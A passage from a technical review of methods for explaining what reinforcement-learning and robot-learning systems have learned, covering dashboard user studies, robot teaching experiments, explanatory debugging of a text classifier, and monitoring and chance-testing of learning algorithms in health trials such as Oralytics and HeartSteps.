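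Only 22 of the 54 participants answered all the control questions about the introduction correctly, which is another reason for caution. Those 22 averaged 82% on the main tasks, which implies an average of about 71% for the other 32. The fairly small gap suggests that participants could answer many of the task questions by finding the right part of a chart, even if they had misunderstood something about the system.

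Students and researchers also made up 82% of the participants, and only 11%, about six people, worked in industry. Results did not differ significantly by job type or degree, but with so few people from industry, only a very large difference would have shown up.

For update explanations, the study's larger limitation is that it didn't test whether people could tell what had changed since an earlier version or which experience had changed it. All 21 steps came after learning had first converged, and the tasks covered only the program's decisions and goals during those steps. A closer test would show people the split values before and after an update, then ask which estimate had changed and what the program would do next. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) did ask people to evaluate updates, but it showed them demonstrations of behaviour rather than values.

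XRL-DINE needs action values, so it doesn't work with policy-based methods such as PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. According to Metzger and colleagues, those methods can cope with drift without an engineer's help, whereas a value-based program may need to explore more before it can learn that its actions now have different effects.

### When the written goal is wrong

The dashboard shows which of the written goals the program is pursuing, under the names that the designers gave them. A label such as "revenue" may not describe what the formula measures. In the study, the revenue reward for one step was

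$$R_{\text{revenue}} = \tau\, n\,\big(d\,R_O + (1-d)\,R_M\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the step, $n$ the average rate of incoming requests and $d$ the dimmer setting. $R_O$ and $R_M$ are the rewards for a request with and without optional extras. Every request therefore counts as income, whoever sends it.

If the shop used this formula, the copying program's 5,000 requests would raise the revenue reward as if the shop had had a very profitable hour, even though it had sold nothing. An engineer asked which goal was doing well could correctly answer "revenue". The dashboard would accurately explain the learning system, but the system would be optimizing for traffic instead of sales.

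A person could still notice the mistake by comparing the revenue line with the shop's bank account. Splitting the reward makes this easier because it shows which part to check, whereas a single total would mix the false income with satisfaction and cost. An omitted goal is harder to notice. If nobody included electricity use in the reward, the dashboard has no bar for it and doesn't show that one is missing.

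Feit and colleagues expect engineers to use their own judgement in this way. An engineer who would rather pay for more servers than lose revenue can look at the bars and change the weights. But weights chosen to suit an explanation may not be the ones the designers want. For the demonstration, the researchers first chose weights that kept any one goal from overwhelming the others, because the tool is designed for trade-offs, and only then tried to match the original measure of the system's performance. This was reasonable in a simulation, but in a real shop the owner's priorities should come first, even if one goal then dominates every chart.

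Even correct goals can be hard to interpret. Feit and colleagues warn that goals may overlap, so that nobody can say what a single bar means. Timing is another problem, because a new server takes time to start and the dimmer works at once. The program may favour the dimmer for its speed, but an engineer could wrongly conclude that servers aren't worth the money.

The study did not include a deliberately faulty reward. Researchers could give engineers a dashboard for a program whose revenue formula wrongly counts requests from bots, along with the shop's sales records, and see how many find the fault. That would test whether the dashboard helps people check a program's goals in addition to naming them.

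### From charts to ordinary language

Many participants found the dashboard hard to use, so explanations written in sentences might suit them better. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (Metzger, Bartel and Laufer, 2023) describes Chat4XAI, which uses ChatGPT to answer questions about a program's decisions without developers having to prepare the questions and answers in advance. The evaluation measured whether the answers match the program's actual decision-making (fidelity) and stay consistent when someone asks again (stability). Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* that techniques such as policy visualisation remain inaccessible to non-experts, and that language models offer an alternative by explaining decisions in ordinary language.

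However, a chatbot can write a fluent sentence that the numbers don't support. After the update in the illustration, it might write that the program now cares more about customers. That would be wrong, because the weight of satisfaction in the reward hasn't changed. The program only expects more satisfaction from adding a server than it did before. A programmer who believed the sentence would look for a fault in the weights, when she should check the response times that produced the new estimate.

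*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) acknowledges that it is still difficult to make sure such explanations are correct. It converts the text into explicit rules, which researchers can then evaluate and improve. A program could check claims about split values more simply, by comparing each statement with the stored numbers.

People seem to like written explanations. In a study with 200 participants, *From Actions to Words* (2025) found that 75.5% preferred its written summaries of a policy to a leading method based on demonstrations. Participants also identified which agent was which at least as well with the summaries, which is better evidence of understanding than their preference. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that laypeople found its explanations as helpful as a human expert's for predicting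 an agent's next action. Both projects explained a policy as it stood, not how learning had changed it.

Explanations don't always improve people's performance. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had people work alongside an AI agent in real time and found no statistically significant improvement from the explanations. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit may depend on a person's expertise. Time may matter too. The engineers with the dashboard spent more than a minute on each question on average, which someone in the middle of a shared task can't do.

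## Studies of people teaching robots and other learning software

The engineers who tested the dashboard examined a program after its learning had settled. A person teaching a robot is present while it learns from her answers, demonstrations and corrections. She often knows which input caused an update, because she supplied that input, but she can't see what the robot learned from it.

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the ways of telling a teacher what a robot has learned into implicit and explicit communication. Communication is implicit when the teacher has to infer the learning from the robot's behaviour, such as the movements it tries or the questions it asks. It is explicit when the robot's software converts what it has learned into a separate signal, such as a sentence, a picture on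 a screen or a squeeze on the wrist. Implicit communication happens whether or not the designers intended it, and it depends on timing. The review notes that if a robot collects several corrections and learns from them all at once, the teacher may be unable to tell which one changed the robot's behaviour.

### Questions that mislead the teacher

A robot can learn what someone wants by showing them two movements and asking which they prefer. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that people also infer something about the robot from these questions, and that the usual way of choosing the questions gives them the wrong impression.

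In one example, a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack them and to carry them close to the table, so that they won't break if they fall. The program has learned from her earlier answers that she wants the dishes stacked, but it is still unsure how high to carry them. If it looks only for the most informative question, it will concentrate on height. It may show her one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and so never stacks them. The program will learn a lot about height from her answer. But because one of the movements left the dishes unstacked, she will probably conclude that the robot still hasn't learned about stacking.

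A better question would show two movements that both end with the dishes stacked, one that stays low and one that starts high and comes down. The program would still learn about height, and the owner could see that it is no longer unsure about stacking.

### The robot's belief and the person's belief

Habibian and colleagues describe two beliefs that a program can use to choose such questions. One is the robot's belief about the person's preferences. As in Brown and colleagues' driver's test, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as height, but here the program has to infer the weights $\theta$. It keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer.

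Nobody could take in such a distribution directly, so the researchers summarise it by the behaviour it would produce. For each plausible set of weights, the program works out the best movement. The summary $z^*$ lists each feature's average and standard deviation over these movements. For the dishes, distance from the stack might have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, while height might have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average distance of 0 means that the robot would stack the dishes, and the standard deviation of 0 means that its estimate leaves no doubt about this.

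The person's belief is about $z^*$. The researchers assume that she remembers the last few questions and expects them to resemble what the robot has learned. If the movements in question $Q$ have average features $\mu_Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_Q$, then

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\right)$$

Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that stacking is settled or that it isn't. For the settled robot, $z$ has the values above. For the unsettled one, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4. The misleading question shows a stacked movement at height 0.1 and an unstacked one, at distance 1 from the stack, at height 0.9. Its values match the unsettled robot's exactly and differ from the settled robot's by a squared distance of 0.51. If the scale factor is the same for both robots, she now gives a 38% chance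 that stacking is settled. After three such questions, she gives an 18% chance. Three questions that stack the dishes both times, at heights 0.2 and 0.8, would instead raise her estimate to 82%.

The program then chooses the question that maximises

$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

Here $I$ is the information the program expects to gain about the weights from her answer $q$, and $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability she would give to the correct summary after seeing the question. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The program asks purely informative questions when $\lambda$ is zero and purely revealing ones when it is very high. The researchers suggest starting at 1.

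The two aims conflict because an informative question can change several features at once, including settled ones, to make the choice as informative as possible. The paper illustrates the conflict with a question whose movements both rise and fall but have the same average height, so that the answer would be useless. That example doesn't fit the paper's formula. If both movements have the same value for height, $\sigma_Q$ is zero for that feature, and the question would suggest that height was settled too.

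Habibian and colleagues also prove that the questions become purely revealing over time, because each answer leaves less to find out. The proof assumes that the person's preferences never change, which is a serious restriction for a robot used over a long period. Once the robot's belief has narrowed, its program calculates that asking about a settled preference would yield almost no information, so it has little reason to offer a real alternative. The owner might see from the questions that the robot is following her old preferences, yet have no answer available that would correct it.

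### What simulated and online participants understood

In simulations with a robot arm and a car, 100 artificial users each answered 20 questions. Purely informative questions conveyed no more about the robot's learning than random ones did, and purely revealing questions taught the robot about as slowly as random ones. The combined method taught the robot as fast as the informative questions did and conveyed its learning as well as the revealing ones.

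The result for learning speed is the more useful of the two, because the artificial users interpreted questions with the same formula that the program was optimising, so its questions were bound to communicate well to them. In the simulations, users who remembered only the latest question never improved their picture of the robot, but remembering three questions was enough for them to improve it.

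The researchers tested the formula in an online survey with 50 participants. Each watched videos of a robot arm asking sets of three revealing questions, then rated how well it had learned three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. In some sets only height was unsettled, and in others both height and distance from the ball were. Participants correctly identified the unsettled preferences in both kinds of set. A follow-up with another 50 participants found no significant difference between questions that varied two preferences together and questions that varied one at a time.

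This is good evidence that people can read revealing questions, at least when there are only three preferences to consider. The survey didn't include any other questions, so it doesn't show whether people read those less well.

### The preference the robot could not learn

That comparison came from two studies with a real robot arm. In one, ten people taught the arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task. They did each task twice, once with informative questions and once with the combined method, without knowing which was which. They rated the combined method's questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on particular parts of the task. They saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot finally learned.

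The paper's text and table disagree about which of two test statistics, 27.81 and 10.55, belongs to "revealing" and which to "focused". Both differences are significant either way. More importantly, the tests have 78 degrees of freedom from ten people, so they count repeated ratings by the same person as separate evidence. This probably makes the results look firmer than they are.

Ratings of this kind also can't show whether people were right about the robot, but the other study, with ten new participants, could. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After twelve questions, participants rated how well it had learned each preference.

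With informative questions, people were undecided about whether the robot had learned each of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the preferences about the shelf and the position but not the one about the cup. The differences were significant for all three preferences.

This experiment resembles the work on planted changes in language models, except that the researchers planted a failure to learn. They therefore knew the right answer, and people judged the robot while it was learning. Few of the studies with people have both advantages. The robot started with no knowledge of anyone's preferences, so anyone who knew what it had learned also knew what had changed. A robot that has worked in a kitchen for a year would need some way to separate this week's learning from what it learned earlier.

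The blocked preference was a fairly easy case because the program's estimate of the cup preference stayed uncertain, and its questions could show that. The study didn't test a robot that had confidently learned the wrong cup. Such a robot would presumably keep offering that cup in its questions, which a teacher might notice even faster. If the program had no feature for cups, it could not build a question to show the gap.

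### Deciding when to stop teaching

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, this time with nothing blocked. They could stop after any question, up to the twelfth, and declare the robot ready to work alone. By the researchers' measure, it was usually ready after two to four questions.

When the robot asked informative questions, participants never became confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined method, they stopped after about six. Its questions grew more alike as the robot learned, and participants correctly took this as a sign that little was left to learn.

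Saving half the questions is useful, but the test covered only one of the two possible mistakes. Every robot in it could learn the task, so nobody could have deployed one that would never be ready. Researchers could combine the two parts of the study by blocking a preference and then letting people decide when to stop. This would show whether revealing questions also keep people from trusting a robot too soon.

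### Showing the learning on a screen or in a headset

All of these questions are implicit communication. For their review, Habibian and colleagues compared implicit with explicit signals in a case study. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a small chair into its base. The arm began with an incomplete policy. When it moved to the wrong place, the person could stop it and guide it to the right one. The program then added the correction to its data and retrained during the session.

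The program trained several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and treated a step as uncertain if the networks disagreed by more than a set amount about where to move next. In the implicit condition, people saw only the arm's movements. In another condition, a computer screen showed a ball at each place the robot had learned to reach, colored green if the robot was confident and red if it was uncertain. In the last, people saw similar markers through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the arm approached an uncertain step.

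| | Movement only | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people identified the leg the robot was working on | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Error in the robot's final positions | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Rated as more trustworthy than movement only | – | Yes | No significant difference |

When the robot's movement was their only cue, people misread it in about a third of trials and taught it the wrong lesson. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leftmost leg, and the person moved it to the rightmost one, thinking this was a correction. A teacher who misunderstands what a robot has learned can cause the next bad update.

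The displays marked where the arm was heading, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The smaller errors are better evidence because they measure what the robot learned from the teaching. People liked the screen best, although the headset and wristband produced the most accurate robot. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

Participants also placed more trust in the robot with the screen. This trust may not be warranted, because the colours show only whether the networks agree. If a teacher guides the arm to the wrong hole and all the networks learn this equally well, the ball still turns green.

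### Naming what the demonstrations left out

Simply watching a robot can leave people unsure what to fix, and a more recent experiment tested whether a sentence helps. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm across a table to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The program can't tell whether she doesn't mind the arm passing close to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Their model of her demonstrations shows why:

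$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a movement, $\phi_i$ measures one feature of it, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently she attended to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects what she does, so inattention to a feature looks the same as indifference to it. This is a practical example of the ambiguity of inferred rewards, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't resolve it.

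The program uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much each feature would vary if the teacher were controlling it, and looks for features that vary more than that. It then names the feature in a fixed sentence, saying for example that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They also taught the arm without guidance, and after watching it perform the task using what it had learned so far. The change in reward below is on a scale where the best available movement scores 1 more than the worst.

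| Before demonstrating, people received | Change in reward after learning | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| A view of the learned behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| A sentence naming the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the sentence led to an improvement, which was small. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was neglecting, while those who heard the sentence mostly said they had focused on the right one. Some people still preferred watching because it gave them a specific movement to correct.

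The gain depended on how the program interpreted the demonstrations, not just on their quality. After the sentence, the program treated new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the others. When the researchers switched this weighting off, the change in reward was −0.017, no better than without guidance. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between them were not significant. The sentence seems to have helped mainly by giving the program good reason to assume that the teacher was attending to the named feature. Explaining what a system has learned can therefore improve its next update by making the person's response easier to interpret, even if the response is no more skilful.

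In the study, however, the sentence was always right because the researchers had chosen the neglected feature themselves. A wrong sentence would direct both the teacher and the weighting to the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues tested the detection step only with simulated teachers.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) makes the person the learner. It used self-explanation and examples containing errors to help people remember a robot's policy. It reports "trends" towards better retention, which are weaker evidence than a demonstrated effect. Remembering a policy is also a different task from noticing that it has changed.

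### Learning that people only imagine

People can also think a robot is learning when it is not. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching and compared when each robot's model was updating with what its teacher could observe. In several of the studies, the robot followed a script or never updated its model, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to adapt their teaching, for example by exaggerating their movements or changing their timing.

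The appearance of learning can influence teachers in useful ways too. In one of the reviewed experiments, a robot changed position between demonstrations but learned only after the last one. People who taught it placed more importance on giving varied examples than people who taught a robot that stayed still.

If a glance can convince a teacher that a robot has understood, then a high rating in the other studies for "revealed what it had learned" is weak evidence that the robot revealed anything true. The blocked-preference experiment is much more convincing, because people had to find a real gap.

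Dallas and colleagues also say that when a robot learns in several ways, for example from demonstrations and then from questions, showing the teacher each stage helps her understand the process and what the robot has learned, but gives her more to do than hiding the stages would. Their review is not systematic, since all 20 papers came from the reference list of one earlier article. None of the robots learned only continuously, although three combined continuous learning with feedback at particular moments.

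### Correcting a text classifier by changing its reasons

Some learning software outside robotics lets users see and edit the reasons for its predictions. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) call this explanatory debugging in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. The program explains each prediction to the user, who explains any corrections back in the same terms.

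Their program sorted messages from online discussion groups into hockey and baseball. For each message, users saw which words had contributed to the prediction, how strongly, and how confident the program was. A bar chart showed the importance of every word for each topic. Users could label a message, as in ordinary training, but they could also add or remove words, or drag a word's bar to change its importance. The program immediately recalculated its predictions, so users could see the effect of each correction.

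The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which compares how common each word is in the two topics and multiplies the ratios. Suppose that, by chance, "thanks" is twice as common in the hockey training messages as in the baseball ones, while "pitcher" is 1.5 times as common in the baseball ones. If the topics start out equally likely, a baseball message containing both words has odds of 2/1.5 in favour of hockey, or a 57% chance, so the program puts it in the wrong folder. A user who sees that "thanks" is responsible can remove it, which lowers the chance of hockey to 40% and applies the same correction to every other message containing the word. Labelling this one message as baseball would also help, but it would shift the estimates for all its words slightly and leave "thanks" in the model.

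In an experiment with 77 people, those using this program understood the learning system 52% better, by the researchers' measure, than those using a conventional version. They also corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The comparison group is an advantage over the dashboard study, and the sample is larger than in any of the in-person robot studies above. But people in the comparison group could only label messages, so the gain in efficiency reflects both the explanations and a more powerful way to make corrections.

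The method also depends on the kind of model. Naive Bayes adds up separate evidence from each word, so a bar chart can show almost everything that drives a prediction, and moving a bar does what the user expects. In a large neural network, a word's effect depends on the other words, so any chart simple enough to read would leave much out, and the network might have no weight that matches a given bar.

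### When the teacher is also the judge

The in-person robot experiments by Habibian's two teams and by Merker and colleagues had ten or twelve participants each, with an average age below 30. Such samples can reveal large differences between conditions but provide little evidence about how often a method fails, or for whom. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) recruited 26 people to study how a robot's guidance changes their teaching. Ten had extensive machine learning experience, whereas someone teaching a robot at home may have none.

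The sessions were also short. A teacher who answers twelve questions in one visit can remember most of them, and her preferences have little time to change. Over months she would forget what she had taught, other people in the house would teach the robot too, and a mistake might appear long after the answer that caused it. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) studied people's perceptions of a learning robot over repeated interactions, which is closer to living with one.

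The rewards were also simple. The dish-stacking and coffee-carrying robots had only a few preferences to learn, and their programs started with the right features. A sentence or a pair of movements can convey most of the remaining uncertainty about four features, but a program with forty would have to select which ones to show, and the teacher would not know what it had left out.

The teacher usually also decided what counted as success, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. One participant in the deployment test changed their mind several times, so the researchers could no longer say when the robot was ready. Merker and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same four objectives, but their study couldn't show whether the robot would recover people's own goals.

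It may be right for the teacher to decide what a robot should do in its owner's kitchen, but in a workplace the goal that matters may be someone else's. Suppose a restaurant's owner wants a robot arm to carry dishes low, and an employee in a hurry teaches it to swing them over people's heads because that is faster. Revealing questions would accurately show the employee that the robot had learned to carry dishes high, and she would declare it ready to deploy. The measures in these studies would count the explanation as a success, even though the robot had learned to do something the owner didn't want.

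## Health trials and medical devices: checking learning against a plan fixed in advance

The restaurant employee could approve a bad lesson because nobody had written down beforehand what the robot was supposed to learn. In clinical trials, by contrast, researchers publish a description of the treatment before the trial begins. If the treatment includes software that learns during the trial, the description has to cover how the software may learn.

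Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The US National Institutes of Health funded their trial, Oralytics, and requires researchers to register such trials in advance so that other scientists can see what the participants received and repeat it. This is difficult when the software changes every week, because no single version is the treatment. The team therefore registered the procedure that produces the versions and tried not to change it. If they had adjusted it whenever they disliked a result, nobody could have said afterwards what the trial had tested.

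Oralytics was meant to improve the brushing of 79 people at risk of dental disease. Each had a toothbrush with sensors and a phone app for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt an hour before the person usually brushed. The plan fixed the information it could use: the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. It also fixed the reward, which was brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective. Every Sunday morning the algorithm updated on everyone's data so far, and the plan left open what it would learn from them.

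The method, Thompson sampling, estimates the advantage of sending a prompt in each situation and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In its basic form, it sends the prompt with a probability equal to its estimated chance that the advantage is above zero. If the estimate is 3 seconds of extra brushing with a standard deviation of 2, that probability is 93%. Oralytics used a smoothed version that kept the probability away from 0 and 1, so the researchers could always compare similar situations with and without a prompt. Because the system also recorded these probabilities, Oralytics meets two of Rege's conditions for estimating an intervention's effect from logs. The estimate would still be unreliable over a whole trial, because the weights for successive decisions multiply.

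Because each person had only 140 decisions, the team pooled everyone's data into one policy. Two people in the same situation therefore had the same chance of a prompt, and the policy may have applied to one participant what it had learned from other people's brushing. In simulations that Trella and colleagues built from the trial data, pooling produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, compared with 69.4 for separate learners. The difference is too small to matter for dental health, but it suggests that pooling did no harm on average.

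### What the monitoring watches

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, define algorithm fidelity as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to preserve the scientific usefulness of the data. They sort possible failures by severity:

| Level | What it threatens | Example |
|---|---|---|
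| Red | Participants' experience or the usefulness of the data | Far too many or too few prompts, or a database that fails to save |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or to fit prompts to the situation | Brushing data that don't arrive |
| Green | Later analysis, if nobody records the problem | An undocumented restart |

Red and yellow failures should trigger an immediate email to the engineers. Many failures are only yellow because the team chose fallback methods in advance. If the app can't get a new schedule of prompts, it uses the last one it received. If the algorithm can't build a schedule, it sends each prompt with a probability of one half. If data are missing or malformed, the system stores what it has but leaves it out of the update.

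*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system in MiWaves, a trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. If a whole update failed, the algorithm kept using its last policy.

All these rules deal with bad data or broken software, and none of the checks described would stop an update because what the algorithm had learned looked wrong. Trella and colleagues say that an online algorithm can be validated only after the trial ends, so what it learns affects participants before anyone has tested it. This is acceptable when the worst outcome is a badly timed reminder to brush. For treatments with side effects, such as drugs, they say the team should restrict the available actions according to the participant's condition.

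The monitoring plan does make a later check possible. Trella and colleagues recommend saving every policy update, the data behind it and the version of the code. Oralytics also saved the probability of each action and the seeds of its random processes. With these records, a researcher can rebuild any Sunday's update to see exactly what changed, or rerun it without one participant's data, which is the simplest form of replay.

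### Failures during the trials

The Oralytics algorithm failed several times. The published list puts some of the failures from late 2023 in 2024, after the trial had ended, and the dates below correct this.

| Failure | Dates | Participants affected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 16–17 November 2023, 24–25 January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Used the last schedule on each phone |
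| It couldn't read its own database | 30 October and 17 November 2023, 21 February 2024 | 1, 1, then 5 | Sent prompts with a probability of one half |
| App data were missing or unreadable | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1, then 1 | Left the data out of updates |

One of these failures happened because the trial grew. As more people joined, the algorithm made more requests for data than another part of the system allowed, and that part stopped responding to them. The engineers then found a more efficient way to request the data.

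The saved schedules kept prompts going for the largest number of people, but they make updates harder to explain. Each morning the system planned prompts for the next 70 days, but a phone downloaded the new plan only when its owner opened the app. Someone who hadn't opened the app for ten days was still getting prompts from an older policy. The explanation "Since Sunday, the system sends fewer morning prompts to people who brush well" could be true of the algorithm but false for that participant.

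In one case, clinical staff noticed from a dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that passed on its schedules hadn't waited long enough to receive them all and had sent some people blank ones. The engineers fixed it the next business day and recorded who had missed what.

In a more serious loss, the system saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, which made it unusable. By the definition above, this should count as a red failure. As of spring 2024, Trella and colleagues reported no red failures caused by the algorithm. Their report may still be accurate, because fidelity covers only what the algorithm causes or controls directly. But a team that monitors only the algorithm can still lose nearly a tenth of its participants' data.

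In MiWaves, the staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day but didn't update the algorithm's list of participants. As a result, the algorithm gave one participant the treatment it had chosen for another. The teams corrected this within a day. Later, the computer ran out of memory during an update. The algorithm restarted with its earlier settings and updated successfully the next day. Anyone who traces something the algorithm learned back to those days needs the green records, because without them the logs would look as if everything had gone as planned.

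### When a lesson may be luck

Even a system that runs perfectly can appear to have learned something it hasn't. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Did we personalize?*, using data from HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged 91 people with high blood pressure to be more active. Five times a day, an app decided whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's surroundings. Each person had a separate learner, which updated every night. Its reward was the logarithm of the person's step count in the half hour after each decision.

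The learner's forecast of a suggestion's advantage in situation $s$ was

$$\hat\Delta(s) = \frac{\mu^\top f(s) - \eta}{\sqrt{f(s)^\top \Sigma f(s)}}$$

where $f(s)$ lists the features of the situation, $\mu$ holds their estimated weights and $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty of those estimates. The number $\eta$ is an allowance for the chance that a suggestion now makes later ones less effective. A higher forecast meant a higher probability of a suggestion, within limits of 20% and 80%.

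For one user, the forecast stayed above zero after the first few days, as if the app had learned that suggestions always helped her. For another, it was mostly positive when his recent activity at that hour had been steady and mostly negative when it had varied. Charts like these can look like evidence of personalisation, which Ghosh and colleagues define as learning which action is better in a situation and then choosing it more often.

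But luck can produce the same charts. Suppose suggestions make no difference to a user, but the user happens to take two long walks just after early suggestions. The forecast rises, and because each night's forecast uses almost the same data as the previous night's, it may stay above zero for weeks. The chart then shows a steady line based on two coincidences.

### Rerunning the learner without the effect

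The test works in four steps:

1. Score the pattern. For the first user, the score is the share of times that the forecast was above zero. For the second, it is the share of times that the forecast would have been higher with varied activity than with steady activity, other things equal. Ghosh and colleagues call a user "interesting" if the score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
2. Fit a model of each user's rewards, then remove the effect in question. To test the first pattern, they set the advantage of a suggestion to zero everywhere. To test the second, they remove only the influence of varied activity on that advantage.
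3. Rerun the learner on each simulated user 500 times. It starts with the same initial beliefs as in the trial, makes new random choices, receives simulated rewards and updates as usual.
4. Compare the real scores, and the number of interesting users, with those from the reruns.

Each simulated user keeps the habits fitted to one real person. Suppose the model predicts that a user's reward at some moment will be 4.0 without a suggestion and 4.3 with one. She received a suggestion, and her actual reward was 4.1, which is 0.2 lower than predicted. The simulation in which suggestions have no benefit keeps that unexplained difference, so her reward at that moment is 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8 whether or not the learner sends a suggestion. If the rerun learner still often concludes that suggestions help her, the original chart isn't evidence that they do.

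The reruns also need to start from the same initial estimates as the trial, which for HeartSteps came from a pilot study. The effects of those estimates should then appear in the reruns too, so they won't be mistaken for something learned during the trial.

| Pattern in the forecasts | Users showing it | Comparison with 500 simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always positive or nearly always negative | 18 of 63 | About 20% of the trials were more extreme |
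| Nearly always positive | 17 of 63 | No trial had as many |
| Depends on how varied recent activity was | 39 of 60 | No trial had as many |
| Depends on whether the user is at home or work | 7 of 12 | No trial had as many |
| Depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | The trials had more |

The designers expected recent app use to be a helpful feature. Results from four users seemed to confirm this, but all four could have arisen by chance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team reconsider how it defines the feature.

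The first two rows seem to conflict because counting positive and negative cases together hid the surplus of positive ones. Many simulated users had forecasts that were nearly always negative, but only one real user did. The allowance $\eta$ probably explains the negative forecasts, since subtracting it makes a suggestion with no benefit look slightly worse than no suggestion. Splitting the count was therefore sensible, but the researchers present the split as a refinement of a null result, and a test chosen after seeing a result is weaker than one chosen beforehand. They describe the whole method as exploratory.

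Researchers can also apply the test to one person. The first user's perfect score never occurred in her 500 reruns, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Of the 18 users with consistently positive or negative forecasts, 13 had scores that the reruns almost never matched. The other five users' scores could have been due to chance.

### How far the HeartSteps results reach

These results depend on the fitted model of rewards being right. In the simulation, the rerun learner chooses its own suggestions, but each user's situations stay as recorded, apart from the running count of recent messages. In Rege's terms, this is partly intervention and partly replay. If a suggestion on Monday changed how active someone was on Tuesday, the simulation would miss it.

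Ghosh and colleagues also reran the algorithm as its designers had intended it to run, but during the trial some data arrived late and the formula for the probabilities changed partway through for a few users. They left out people with too little usable data, so the finding about location rests on only 12 people.

Passing the test doesn't show that the learning served the trial's purpose. The trial aimed to increase physical activity, but the reward covered only half an hour. If a person takes her planned five o'clock walk at noon instead, the learner receives a full reward even though she walks no further than she would have anyway. The rerun would still correctly show that the learner had found a real effect on the reward.

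### Two lessons that held up and one that didn't

Trella and colleagues applied the same method to Oralytics. They considered 16 situations, combining morning or evening with different levels of brushing, prompts and app use. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times as if sending a prompt then had no advantage, and compared the algorithm's estimates from the real trial with those from the simulations.

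The algorithm seemed to learn that prompts work in the evening for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also seemed to learn that prompts don't work in the morning for people who had brushed almost long enough, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Both results differed clearly from the simulations.

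A third apparent lesson did not hold up. During the trial, the estimated advantage rose in the morning for people who brushed badly, had received more prompts and hadn't opened the app. The rise looked like steady learning on a chart, but simulations without any advantage looked much the same.

This is the clearest case from a real deployment in which a plausible explanation of an update failed a check. A dashboard of the algorithm's current estimates would have shown all three lessons in the same way, and a dentist reading it would have found the third as believable as the first. The evidence for the two lessons that passed is weaker than it may seem, because one or two of the 16 situations might stand out by luck, and Trella and colleagues judged the curves by how they moved apart, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

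### Larger trials in 2025 and 2026

Whether the learning helped anyone is a separate question that requires comparison groups to answer. Oralytics and MiWaves had none because every participant received the learning version, but two larger trials included them.

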